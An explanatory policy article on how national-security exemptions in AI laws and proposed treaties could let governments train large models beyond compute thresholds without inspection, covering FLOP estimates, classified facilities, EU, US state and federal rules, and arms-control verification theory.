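# National-security exemptions from AI training limits: classified computing and the limits of inspection

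## What training limits, exemptions and classified computing are

A training limit is a rule that caps how large an AI model anyone may train, or specifies whom a developer must inform about training one. A few such rules are laws that bind companies, while others exist only in draft treaties between states. A national-security exemption, also called a carve-out, is a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence activity from a rule, or from its inspections or disclosures. Lawmakers write such clauses into many kinds of regulation, usually to prevent secrets from leaking through inspectors' files. The exemption matters more than usual for AI training because armed forces and intelligence agencies may have both the money and the motive to train large models themselves, and their computers are harder for outsiders to examine than almost anyone else's. An exempt government could in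 principle train a model without anyone outside it knowing.

### Training, and the quantity regulators count

A large model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. During training, software feeds a language model a piece of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, the developer then refines the model on narrower data or rewards it for good answers.

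Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

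Regulators care about what a model can do, and use the number of operations in its training as a proxy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, says that limiting capability directly would be preferable, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with capability, is easy to calculate and can be estimated before training starts, and that an outside party such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. The argument is stronger for secret models, because a regulator cannot test a model it doesn't know exists, while the chips and electricity used to train it exist whether or not anyone announces the result.

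A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds in general as simple decision rules that compare a quantity with a fixed value and put whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10^26. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the first model to pass 10^26 was probably xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and the trend pointed to about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

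### Working out the size of a run

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies under the AI Act, gives a formula that needs only four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Take 10,000 Nvidia H100s, for some years the standard AI chip, running for 90 days. The Commission puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second. No large cluster reaches its peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the usual share for big runs at 30 to 50 per cent, so 40 is a fair guess:

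10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is three times the European threshold and a little under a third of 10^26. To reach 10^26, the operator would need about 32,500 chips for the same 90 days, or the same 10,000 chips for nearly ten months. Because training compute depends on both the number of chips and how long they run, a limit on it does not cap the size of a building, and an observer who knows only how many chips a site holds does not know what the operator has trained there.

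Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure mixed fleets in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips by comparing their peak speeds. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and the cluster in the example is less than a thousandth of that.

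Converting chips into operations is easy to get wrong because the result depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic, which is coarser and faster. An H100 runs at about twice the 989 trillion figure in 8-bit, since that figure is for 16-bit. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so training in 8-bit can roughly double the official count for the same chips. The draft treaty's estimate that 16 H100s need around a week for 10^22 FLOP is right only at 8-bit speeds; with the numbers used above, they would need 18 days. A factor of two rarely matters when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it can decide whether a training run close to a threshold crosses it.

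People also disagree about which operations belong in the total. The Commission includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, but excludes failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually adds about one per cent and many firms may fine-tune the same model.

The larger problem is that training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly strong models. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it use more compute on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the existing threshold regimes, found none that imposes duties based on this kind of compute. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) still defends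 monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run requires chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is complete. That is a good argument for a warning system, but a weaker one for a fixed cap meant to last ten years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that even for ordinary civilian training runs, the three jurisdictions it reviews all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Under today's rules, an exempt security agency mostly avoids a duty to report. The proposed treaties add inspectors and monitoring devices, so an exemption from them would cover much more.

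### What makes a facility classified

A classified facility is a site whose work, equipment or users are secret by law. Only people with a security clearance may enter. A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, to trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Even people with a clearance see only what their job requires. An engineer from a civilian regulator who has no clearance cannot enter, and neither can a foreign inspector.

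Computers in classified facilities run on networks isolated from the public internet. Logs of chip activity stay on those networks until an authorized person releases them, so the remote checks that a cloud company might run on a commercial customer do not work there.

The details of intelligence budgets are also secret, so the published totals don't show whether any of the money bought AI chips. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes a single yearly total for the national intelligence programme. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) gives that total as $73.3 billion and rules out disclosing any classified figures within it. Military intelligence has a separate published total. The Pentagon requested $33.6 billion for it in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional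 Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

Under ODNI's *ICD 705*, the directive on secure rooms, staff may process, store, use or discuss the most tightly held intelligence only in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF. According to *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, 2025), written by a lawyer for landlords, the 2025 update to the directive requires shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors to stop electronic emissions from escaping, along with filtered power lines and stricter control of who enters. Accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months. Contractors rent SCIF space in private buildings, so a classified facility is not necessarily government-owned.

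Government inspectors examine these facilities thoroughly. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) notes that each one must pass a formal inspection for its protection against theft, leaks and interception. The inspectors' job does not include checking whether the computers inside have exceeded a training limit.

Few of these boundaries match those of a data centre. Daley observes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Such mixed use complicates any exemption, because exempting the whole building would also shelter the commercial work, while exempting only certain work would leave inspectors to distinguish between jobs on the same chips.

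### How security can limit a rule

"Exemption" covers several arrangements that differ a good deal in what they leave standing. The examples here are invented.

| Form of limit | What still applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rule does not apply | Nothing | A treaty caps training at 10^26 FLOP "except for national defence", and a defence ministry lawfully trains at ten times that. |
| The rule applies, but inspectors may not enter | The cap and any duty to report | The ministry must obey the cap, and inspectors may visit every data centre in the country except its own. |
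| The rule applies, but the state may redact its reports | The cap and a duty to report something | The ministry files a yearly account of its large runs with the sites, chip counts and totals blacked out. |
| A civilian site becomes a security asset | The whole rule, until the government makes the claim | A cloud company takes on one intelligence contract, and its government closes the entire campus to inspectors. |

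Exempting security work from a training limit changes what a state may lawfully do. Denying inspectors access or redacting reports leaves the limit in force but makes compliance harder to check. Training is covert when a run exceeds an agreed threshold and is hidden from those entitled to know of it. If a treaty does not apply to defence at all, no one is entitled to know of military runs, so even a huge one could go unseen without violating the treaty. A national-security claim over a civilian site is the hardest of these cases to plan for, because a state can make it years after the other parties signed on the understanding that the site was open.

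An exemption gives an agency the opportunity to train a model above the limits, but it is not evidence that any agency has done so. An agency with no large model may still want to keep inspectors out to protect the names of its staff or the targets of its surveillance. A lack of reports from an exempt site is not evidence that it has followed the limits either, because the site would look the same on paper with or without a forbidden model.

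### Secret use and secret sites

A state could hide a training run inside a known data centre, or it could hide the data centre itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks for a verifier: confirming that known data centres have no large undeclared uses, and confirming that no other large clusters exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) likewise separates unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centres. At a known site, the verifier needs to learn what the chips are doing from logs, network traffic or power readings, whereas a secret site's location is itself what the verifier needs to find.

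Whether it is harder to monitor known computing sites or to find hidden ones depends on inspectors' access. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect monitoring of known sites to keep working even as dangerous models come to need less compute. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Their confidence about known sites assumes that inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips and that there is power to shut a facility down. They set aside questions of sovereignty, but a national-security exemption raises those questions and denies inspectors the access their conclusion requires. Monitoring a classified data centre whose location is public may therefore be harder than finding a hidden site.

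Baker and colleagues reason that a cheating state will pick whichever of the two routes carries the lower risk of discovery, so a regime as a whole is roughly as strong as its weakest part. The wording of an exemption affects both routes. If a state must declare its military data centres but may keep inspectors out, it can lawfully keep their use secret. If it need not declare them, it can also lawfully keep the sites secret, and chips that go to an exempt buyer drop out of the public count without anyone breaking a rule.

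Arms control has long had tools for both problems, and writers on AI have borrowed three of its terms. National technical means are a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and intercepted signals. They need no permission, so they are the natural way to look for undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. Managed access is inspection under agreed restrictions that protect unrelated secrets. The host might cover some equipment or keep inspectors to a set route, and the inspectors might still confirm that no forbidden training run is under way without learning what the machines are working on. Managed access suits a declared facility, which is one that its government has reported to the other parties or to an inspectorate.

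A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that another party suspects, whether declared or not. Wasil and colleagues take the model from the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Challenge inspections connect the other two tools, since the suspicion may well start with a satellite image and the visit may well proceed under managed access. They also depend on the host state admitting the inspectors, and a state with a broad enough security clause could lawfully refuse.

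## What current AI laws and agreements exempt

No law or agreement in this section forbids anyone to train a model of any size. They only require or encourage developers to publish, report and assess. Their wording still matters because a future cap on training could easily include the same security clauses. New York and Illinois have already copied some of California's almost word for word. Most of these laws and agreements would not cover governments even without a security clause, because they regulate companies that sell or release models, and a ministry that trains a model for its own use does neither.

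### The EU AI Act and the word "exclusively"

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This is the broadest kind of exemption, because the Act does not apply to these systems at all. It covers any type of entity, including private contractors. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), a legal commentary published by Verfassungsblog, reports that negotiators settled the article in the final stages of talks.

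The exclusion depends on a system's purpose. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that guides courts but does not bind them, describes how this works. Suppose an army commissions a system to translate intercepted messages. The Act does not apply while only the army uses it. If a relief agency borrows the system for a month, the Act applies to that use, and the agency must make sure the system complies. If the supplier offers the system to both armies and police forces from the start, the supplier must comply, but the army's own use stays outside the Act. If the army instead buys a civilian translation product, its military use is outside the Act even if the software is unmodified.

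These rules stop a supplier from escaping the Act by adding one military customer. They are less useful for learning about a training run, because the Act covers a military system only when somebody puts it to civilian use, which may be years after training. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who thinks this is too late because by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developers collected their data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that military AI is ungoverned, since procurement and certification standards already apply to it. Those standards may well make a system more reliable, but the buyer enforces them, and they don't obviously require a ministry to tell outsiders how much compute it has used.

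### A model that a ministry trains and never markets

Article 2(3) refers to AI systems. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot, while a general-purpose model is the trained network inside it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the Act defines the two separately. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider that places such a model on the EU market then has duties that include notifying the European Commission.

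Suppose a defence ministry trains a model with three times as much compute as the threshold and does not sell, license or publish it. Because the model never reaches the market, the ministry has no duties under the Act, even without claiming a national-security exemption. It needs the exclusion in Article 2(3) only if it builds the model into a tool, say for intelligence analysts, because putting a system into service can bring the system under the Act and, according to another recital, the model inside it too. The exclusion covers the tool while only the analysts use it, but if the ministry passes it to the tax office, that use is not covered.

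The law is less clear if a company trains the same model for the ministry and hands over the weights for payment, because that looks like supplying a model on the market. Read literally, Article 2(3) excludes systems but not models, so the company would owe the full set of duties even though only the ministry will ever use the model. The company could reply that the article also preserves national governments' powers over national security, and that legislators who exempted a military chatbot can hardly have meant to regulate the model inside it. The company's reading is probably closer to what the drafters wanted, but it relies more on the article's purpose than on its wording.

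If a company trains a model for the general public and also sells it to a ministry, the civilian sales bring the model under the Act, and the usual duties apply. A Verfassungsblog post suggests that security agencies may lack the money and capacity to develop AI without industry, and notes that useful AI typically starts with commercial providers. If so, the Act already covers much of the training behind military AI in Europe. The Act leaves a gap when a ministry pays for its own large training run.

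The EU's powers of investigation have the same limit. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points to Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which let the EU's AI Office demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models. A model that a ministry never markets has no provider as the Act defines the term, so the Office has no one to investigate. The Act therefore gives inspectors no reason to visit a military data centre, though it does not bar them from one.

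### Where national security ends

The exclusion's scope depends on the meaning of "national security", which EU governments do not all define the same way. In its 2020 ruling *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU's Court of Justice described it as the primary interest in protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. EU law describes public security, which the AI Act does regulate, in nearly the same terms. The court distinguishes the two by the kind of threat. A threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disturbances and serious crime.

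Verfassungsblog doubts that anyone can apply this test in advance, when a developer has to decide which law governs a product it is about to sell. Intelligence services and police forces also increasingly work together, which blurs the line further. Civil-society groups fear that governments will stretch the term to cover areas such as border management. Governments have an obvious incentive to do the same with a training run, since one large model can serve both counter-terrorism analysts and immigration officers, and only the counter-terrorism use is plausibly exempt.

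The 2020 ruling also casts doubt on the exemption for contractors. The court held that the national-security exception covers purely governmental activity, and that EU rules apply once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. Verfassungsblog argues that the AI Act's exemption for private entities conflicts with the court's case law, which would override the Act. Such a judgment would matter a good deal for training, because a ministry that wants a large model will probably rent chips or hire engineers from a company. It would not affect an army that trains models on its own machines with its own staff.

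EU data-protection law still applies to the processing of personal data used for an exempt system if that data came from private firms, such as internet providers. A data-protection authority could therefore have grounds to ask what data went into a model exempt from the AI Act. But data-protection law does not cover the amount of compute.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence entirely. Parties may also choose not to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

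The second clause leaves more legal obligations in force. According to Verfassungsblog, the convention's explanatory report lists treaties that continue to bind the parties, including the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. Someone harmed by an intelligence agency's use of a model could still bring a human-rights claim, though it would concern the harm rather than the training. The AI convention sets no compute threshold and provides for no inspection of data centres, so its exemption does not weaken any check on training. The exemption matters more as a precedent, because the states that wrote the convention could agree on a binding AI treaty only by leaving defence out.

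### California's SB 53

California's statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to anyone who trains, or begins to train, a "frontier model" with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Every three months or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models.

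The mildest security provision lets a developer black out parts of its published documents to protect US national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the complete version for five years. It must still publish the documents, but it makes the first decision about what to withhold. The state's own annual report on safety incidents must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

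SB 53 also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not change the compute threshold, so a company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model for the Pentagon is still a frontier developer. But it need not assess the danger from the Pentagon's lawful use of the model. The exclusion also narrows whistleblower protection, because the statute protects certain employees who report a serious public danger resulting from catastrophic risk, and lawful federal activity does not count as a source of that risk. Those employees are still protected if they report that the company has violated the statute itself.

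Section 5 contains the provision that could do most to hide a training run. The act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Suppose a contract requires a company to train a model, deliver it to an intelligence agency and keep its existence secret. Handing a model to a third party for use counts as deployment, which normally requires a public transparency report. The company can't publish the report without breaking the contract, so the duty to publish does not apply, but duties that don't conflict with the contract still do.

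The word "strictly" probably means that mere inconvenience is not enough. But the agency and the company write the contract, and California is not a party to it. If the contract is classified, state officials may never learn that a duty has lapsed. This comes close to letting a government turn civilian work into a security asset just by signing a contract. Under another clause, the act does not apply wherever federal law preempts it.

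SB 53 applies to a "person" but doesn't define the word, so the text leaves open whether a government agency can be a frontier developer. The question hardly matters for federal agencies, because the US Constitution bars states from regulating federal operations without the consent of Congress. It could matter for contractors, such as the private company that runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear-weapons laboratory in California, for the Department of Energy. If the laboratory trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the state could argue that the company was the "person" that trained it. The company would presumably cite its federal contract as a defense.

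### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same 10^26 threshold. Both repeat California's right to redact and its exclusion of lawful federal activity. They define "person" more clearly, because each ends its list with "any other nongovernmental organization" or group. A defence ministry or intelligence agency is therefore not a frontier developer under either act, but a company that trains a model under contract to one can be.

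California's contract clause was not copied along with the rest of its law. New York exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and universities that do academic research, but not federal contracts. The Illinois bill, as engrossed before final passage, has no such clause in its rules for developers either. In those states, a company with a secret federal contract would have to rely on redactions or argue that federal law overrides state law. It would probably win that argument for properly classified information, but in California it would not need to make the argument because the exemption is written into the law.

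The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people, but it doesn't have to list chips, sites or training runs. The act also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* observes that the three state laws reach practically every major developer in the world, because residents of those states can use their models. That reasoning doesn't apply to a classified model, which has no public users.

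Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the date. The auditor may see unredacted versions of the published documents, but to protect national security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, take no notes and remove no copies. These conditions restrict how the auditor works without stopping the audit, much as managed access does for an arms inspector. However, the state receives only a redacted audit report. Illinois also cannot grant security clearances, and an auditor without one would probably not see classified material.

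The California, Illinois and New York laws all allow federal incident-reporting rules to replace their own. California and Illinois allow this even if the federal rules don't require reports to the state. New York requires developers to send the state copies of their reports at the same time as they report to federal authorities. If the federal government routed incident reports to a security agency, New York would have the best claim to see them.

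### From a reporting rule to a secret threshold

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the 10^26 figure to federal Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required companies developing models above that size to report on them. The order called for a separate national security memorandum on AI in military and intelligence systems, so security agencies never came under the reporting rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts.

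The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) tells officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it is not meant to create a licensing requirement.

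This order has no compute threshold and would not reveal a training run of any size, civilian or military, unless the developer came forward. It does not direct the NSA or the armed forces to submit models they train themselves, so it needs no exemption for them. The criteria for a covered model are secret, so an outside observer cannot tell whether a given model should have qualified, which makes the order a poor basis for checking compliance. RUSI contrasts this with the AI Act, whose powers of access rest on published law. The order does let officials share their assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate, so RUSI slightly overstates the problem when it objects that nobody outside can see the American criteria.

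The US government can quickly treat a civilian model as a matter of national security. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. RUSI reports that the company cut off all its customers because it could not easily comply in any other way. The directive used export-control powers and did not concern a training limit. But most inspectors under a treaty would be foreign nationals, so an order in the same terms would keep them away from a model even in a wholly commercial data centre, without any exemption clause in an AI law.

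The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as saying that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws.

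The accord commits companies to control their own work but places no obligations on the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. No security exemption appears in the published accounts. If Congress turned the four layers into law, it would have to decide whether an outside auditor may examine a model that a company has trained for a classified customer, which the accord does not cover.

### China and the wider pattern

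China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a model that the Chinese armed forces trained for their own use would fall outside them. The AI Act's duties on providers similarly do not apply to a European ministry's model if it is not put on the market.

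It is harder to establish how common explicit carve-outs are. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and Brazil. They report that exclusions comparable to the AI Act's "recur across the sample", but they do not count these exclusions because their study left out defence and national-security instruments. They explain that governments often do not publish such instruments, and that a researcher cannot distinguish an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. Some of these governments may therefore impose strict internal limits on military training, but it is equally possible that none do.

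Only 22 per cent of the provisions found by the same study are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions it covers legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. In most of the sample, civilian developers have few binding duties from which a security agency could claim exemption.

The table compares the kinds of limit that national security places on each instrument. None of the instruments provides for state inspectors to enter data centres and measure training, so none contains a clause to keep them out.

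| Instrument | Compute threshold | How security limits the rule | A model that a government trains and keeps for security use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, presumed systemic risk | The rule does not apply to exclusively military, defence or national-security systems | Outside: never on the market, and the exclusion covers systems built on it |
| Council of Europe convention | None | The rule does not apply to defence; parties may leave out national security | Outside, or optional for national security; other human-rights duties remain |
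| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Redaction; no duty to assess risk from lawful federal activity; yields to a strictly conflicting federal contract | "Person" undefined; federal agencies outside in practice |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Redaction; no duty to assess risk from lawful federal activity | Outside: only nongovernmental persons count |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in New York, plus security conditions on the auditor's access | Outside: only nongovernmental persons count |
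| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Separate track for military and intelligence AI | Outside: the reporting duty fell on companies |
| US order of June 2026 | None; classified test of cyber capability | The standard itself is secret | No duty to submit it |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None reported | No exemption reported | Outside: only companies made commitments |
| China's interim measures, 2023 | None | Scope limited to public services | Outside: no service to the public |

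## The case for keeping military and intelligence computing exempt

### Sovereignty and international law

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains why the Act exempts security work. It relies partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Member states never gave the EU that power, so the EU has a weak claim to regulate national security. For armies, the recital adds that public international law, the treaties and custom that bind states, is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. For intelligence services, it cites the operational needs of their work and the national rules that already cover it.

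Defenders of the exemption can make a strong case that a regulator who checks hiring software for bias has no obvious way to judge a tool that picks targets. The laws of war at least address the right problem, because they require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian deaths against military gain.

The argument works well against an EU product law but much less well against a treaty on training. Article 4(2) settles whether the EU or a member state decides, but a member state can still accept a limit by treaty, as France did with chemical weapons. A treaty that capped training would itself be public international law. The laws of war govern how an army uses a model but don't limit the compute that goes into it. National rules for intelligence work might, but Schwab and colleagues note that governments often don't publish such rules.

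### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rival states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when a limit would save both of them money, because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons would also see other things. A rival could use that information to plan an attack or build up its own forces more effectively. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in their view because an honest state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

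A deal is therefore possible only if some level of access meets two requirements. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating is not worthwhile, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which they call the security requirement.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could rule out inspections of a classified computing site. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^26 FLOP, and the host state has a site large enough to exceed the cap. The host would gain 30 points from a secret run that went unnoticed and lose 20 if the rival caught it. The host has no expected gain from cheating when the chance of detection, p, satisfies 20p ≥ 30(1 − p), which means p is at least 60 per cent. The rival values the treaty at 10 points, so it will comply as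 long as it would gain less than that by exploiting the host's secrets.

| Access the host allows | Chance of catching a forbidden run | Value to the rival of what else it learns: commercial site | The same: classified site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the rival relies on satellites and spies | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Chip counts and power records | 45% | 1 | 6 |
| Escorted visits | 65% | 4 | 14 |
| Continuous access to halls and logs | 95% | 9 | 40 |

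At the commercial site, escorted visits are enough to deter cheating and reveal only 4 points' worth of secrets, so the two states can agree. At the classified site, chip counts and power records are safe to share but expose too few violations. Visits would expose enough, but they would also reveal secrets worth more to the rival than the treaty. Even a host with no secret run would refuse them, because the rival cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors see. Coe and Vaynman's model adds repeated bargaining, in which one state can reward the other for complying, but it has the same two requirements. They expect the conflict between those requirements to be worst at government sites, where what inspectors want to count is kept beside other secrets.

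Daley applies this reasoning to AI. To find out whether a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do security work. Better analysis helps the monitor catch violations, but it also lets it infer more from harmless-looking records, including old ones it has kept. Daley fears a loop in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, its rival becomes doubtful and demands more access, and the demand increases the fear of spying. Daley still favours limited monitoring, so the warning supports designing the monitoring carefully at least as much as it supports an exemption.

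History offers some support for limiting only what states can check from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed in Washington and London to limit the size, total tonnage and guns of their large warships, without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade. The same powers never managed to limit armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to military ones, and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain resisted such inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop trusting Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany.

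The parallel has an important flaw. A limit on battleships had some value even though aircraft were exempt, because aircraft are a different weapon. But a model trained on military chips may be no different from one trained on commercial chips, so exempting classified sites is more like limiting only the battleships built in private shipyards. In the invented example, a host with an exemption could move its large run to the classified site and collect its 30 points lawfully.

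The conflict Coe and Vaynman describe is also not necessarily permanent. They write that American and Soviet negotiators redesigned their inspections of medium-range missiles in the 1980s to reveal less, and both sides then accepted them. If a similar redesign cut the value of what escorted visits reveal from 14 points to 8, the classified site could come under the treaty too.

### Regulating civilian AI first

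A narrower agreement might still be worth having if states can reach it sooner. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting minimum standards of AI oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. This would give countries a commercial reason to join. The approach borrows from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. National regulators would deal with companies directly, so states with leading developers would have less reason to fear the theft of industrial secrets.

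Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as all AI except what is "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They also write that the distinction depends on how the technology is applied. These two criteria can conflict. If a company trains a model for the public and an army later adopts it, the model is civilian by origin but military by use. A limit on training would have to use origin, because nobody can be sure of a model's eventual uses when its training begins.

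Trager and colleagues argue for starting with civilian AI partly because private companies produced most of the leading models in 2022, when US firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Governments were also already discussing civilian rules, and Trager and colleagues did not want those rules to wait for arms control, which tends to be slow and often fails.

In the summary of *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say they left out military and intelligence systems because they expect these to need a distinct approach. They do not defend a permanent exemption. They call military use of AI an urgent problem that states should work on in parallel, and they warn that armies may compete more recklessly than companies. They also hope that civilian rules will influence armies indirectly, since armies buy much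 of their technology from civilian suppliers, and that monitoring methods tested on companies could later be adapted for governments.

The promise that starting with civilian AI would bring rules quickly has not held up especially well. Three years later, Schwab and colleagues found that binding duties on civilian developers were still rare outside the EU. But countries would hardly have agreed faster on rules that also covered armies. The greater risk in starting with civilian AI is that the temporary exemption becomes permanent, because security agencies that build large computing sites in the meantime will have more to lose when the second round of talks begins.

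### Spying and the threat of sabotage

States might also restrain each other's secret projects without inspectors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. If each side believes that the other can find and cripple its most dangerous projects, neither has much to gain from starting one. An exemption clause would then matter less, because rivals could still spy on and attack exempt projects.

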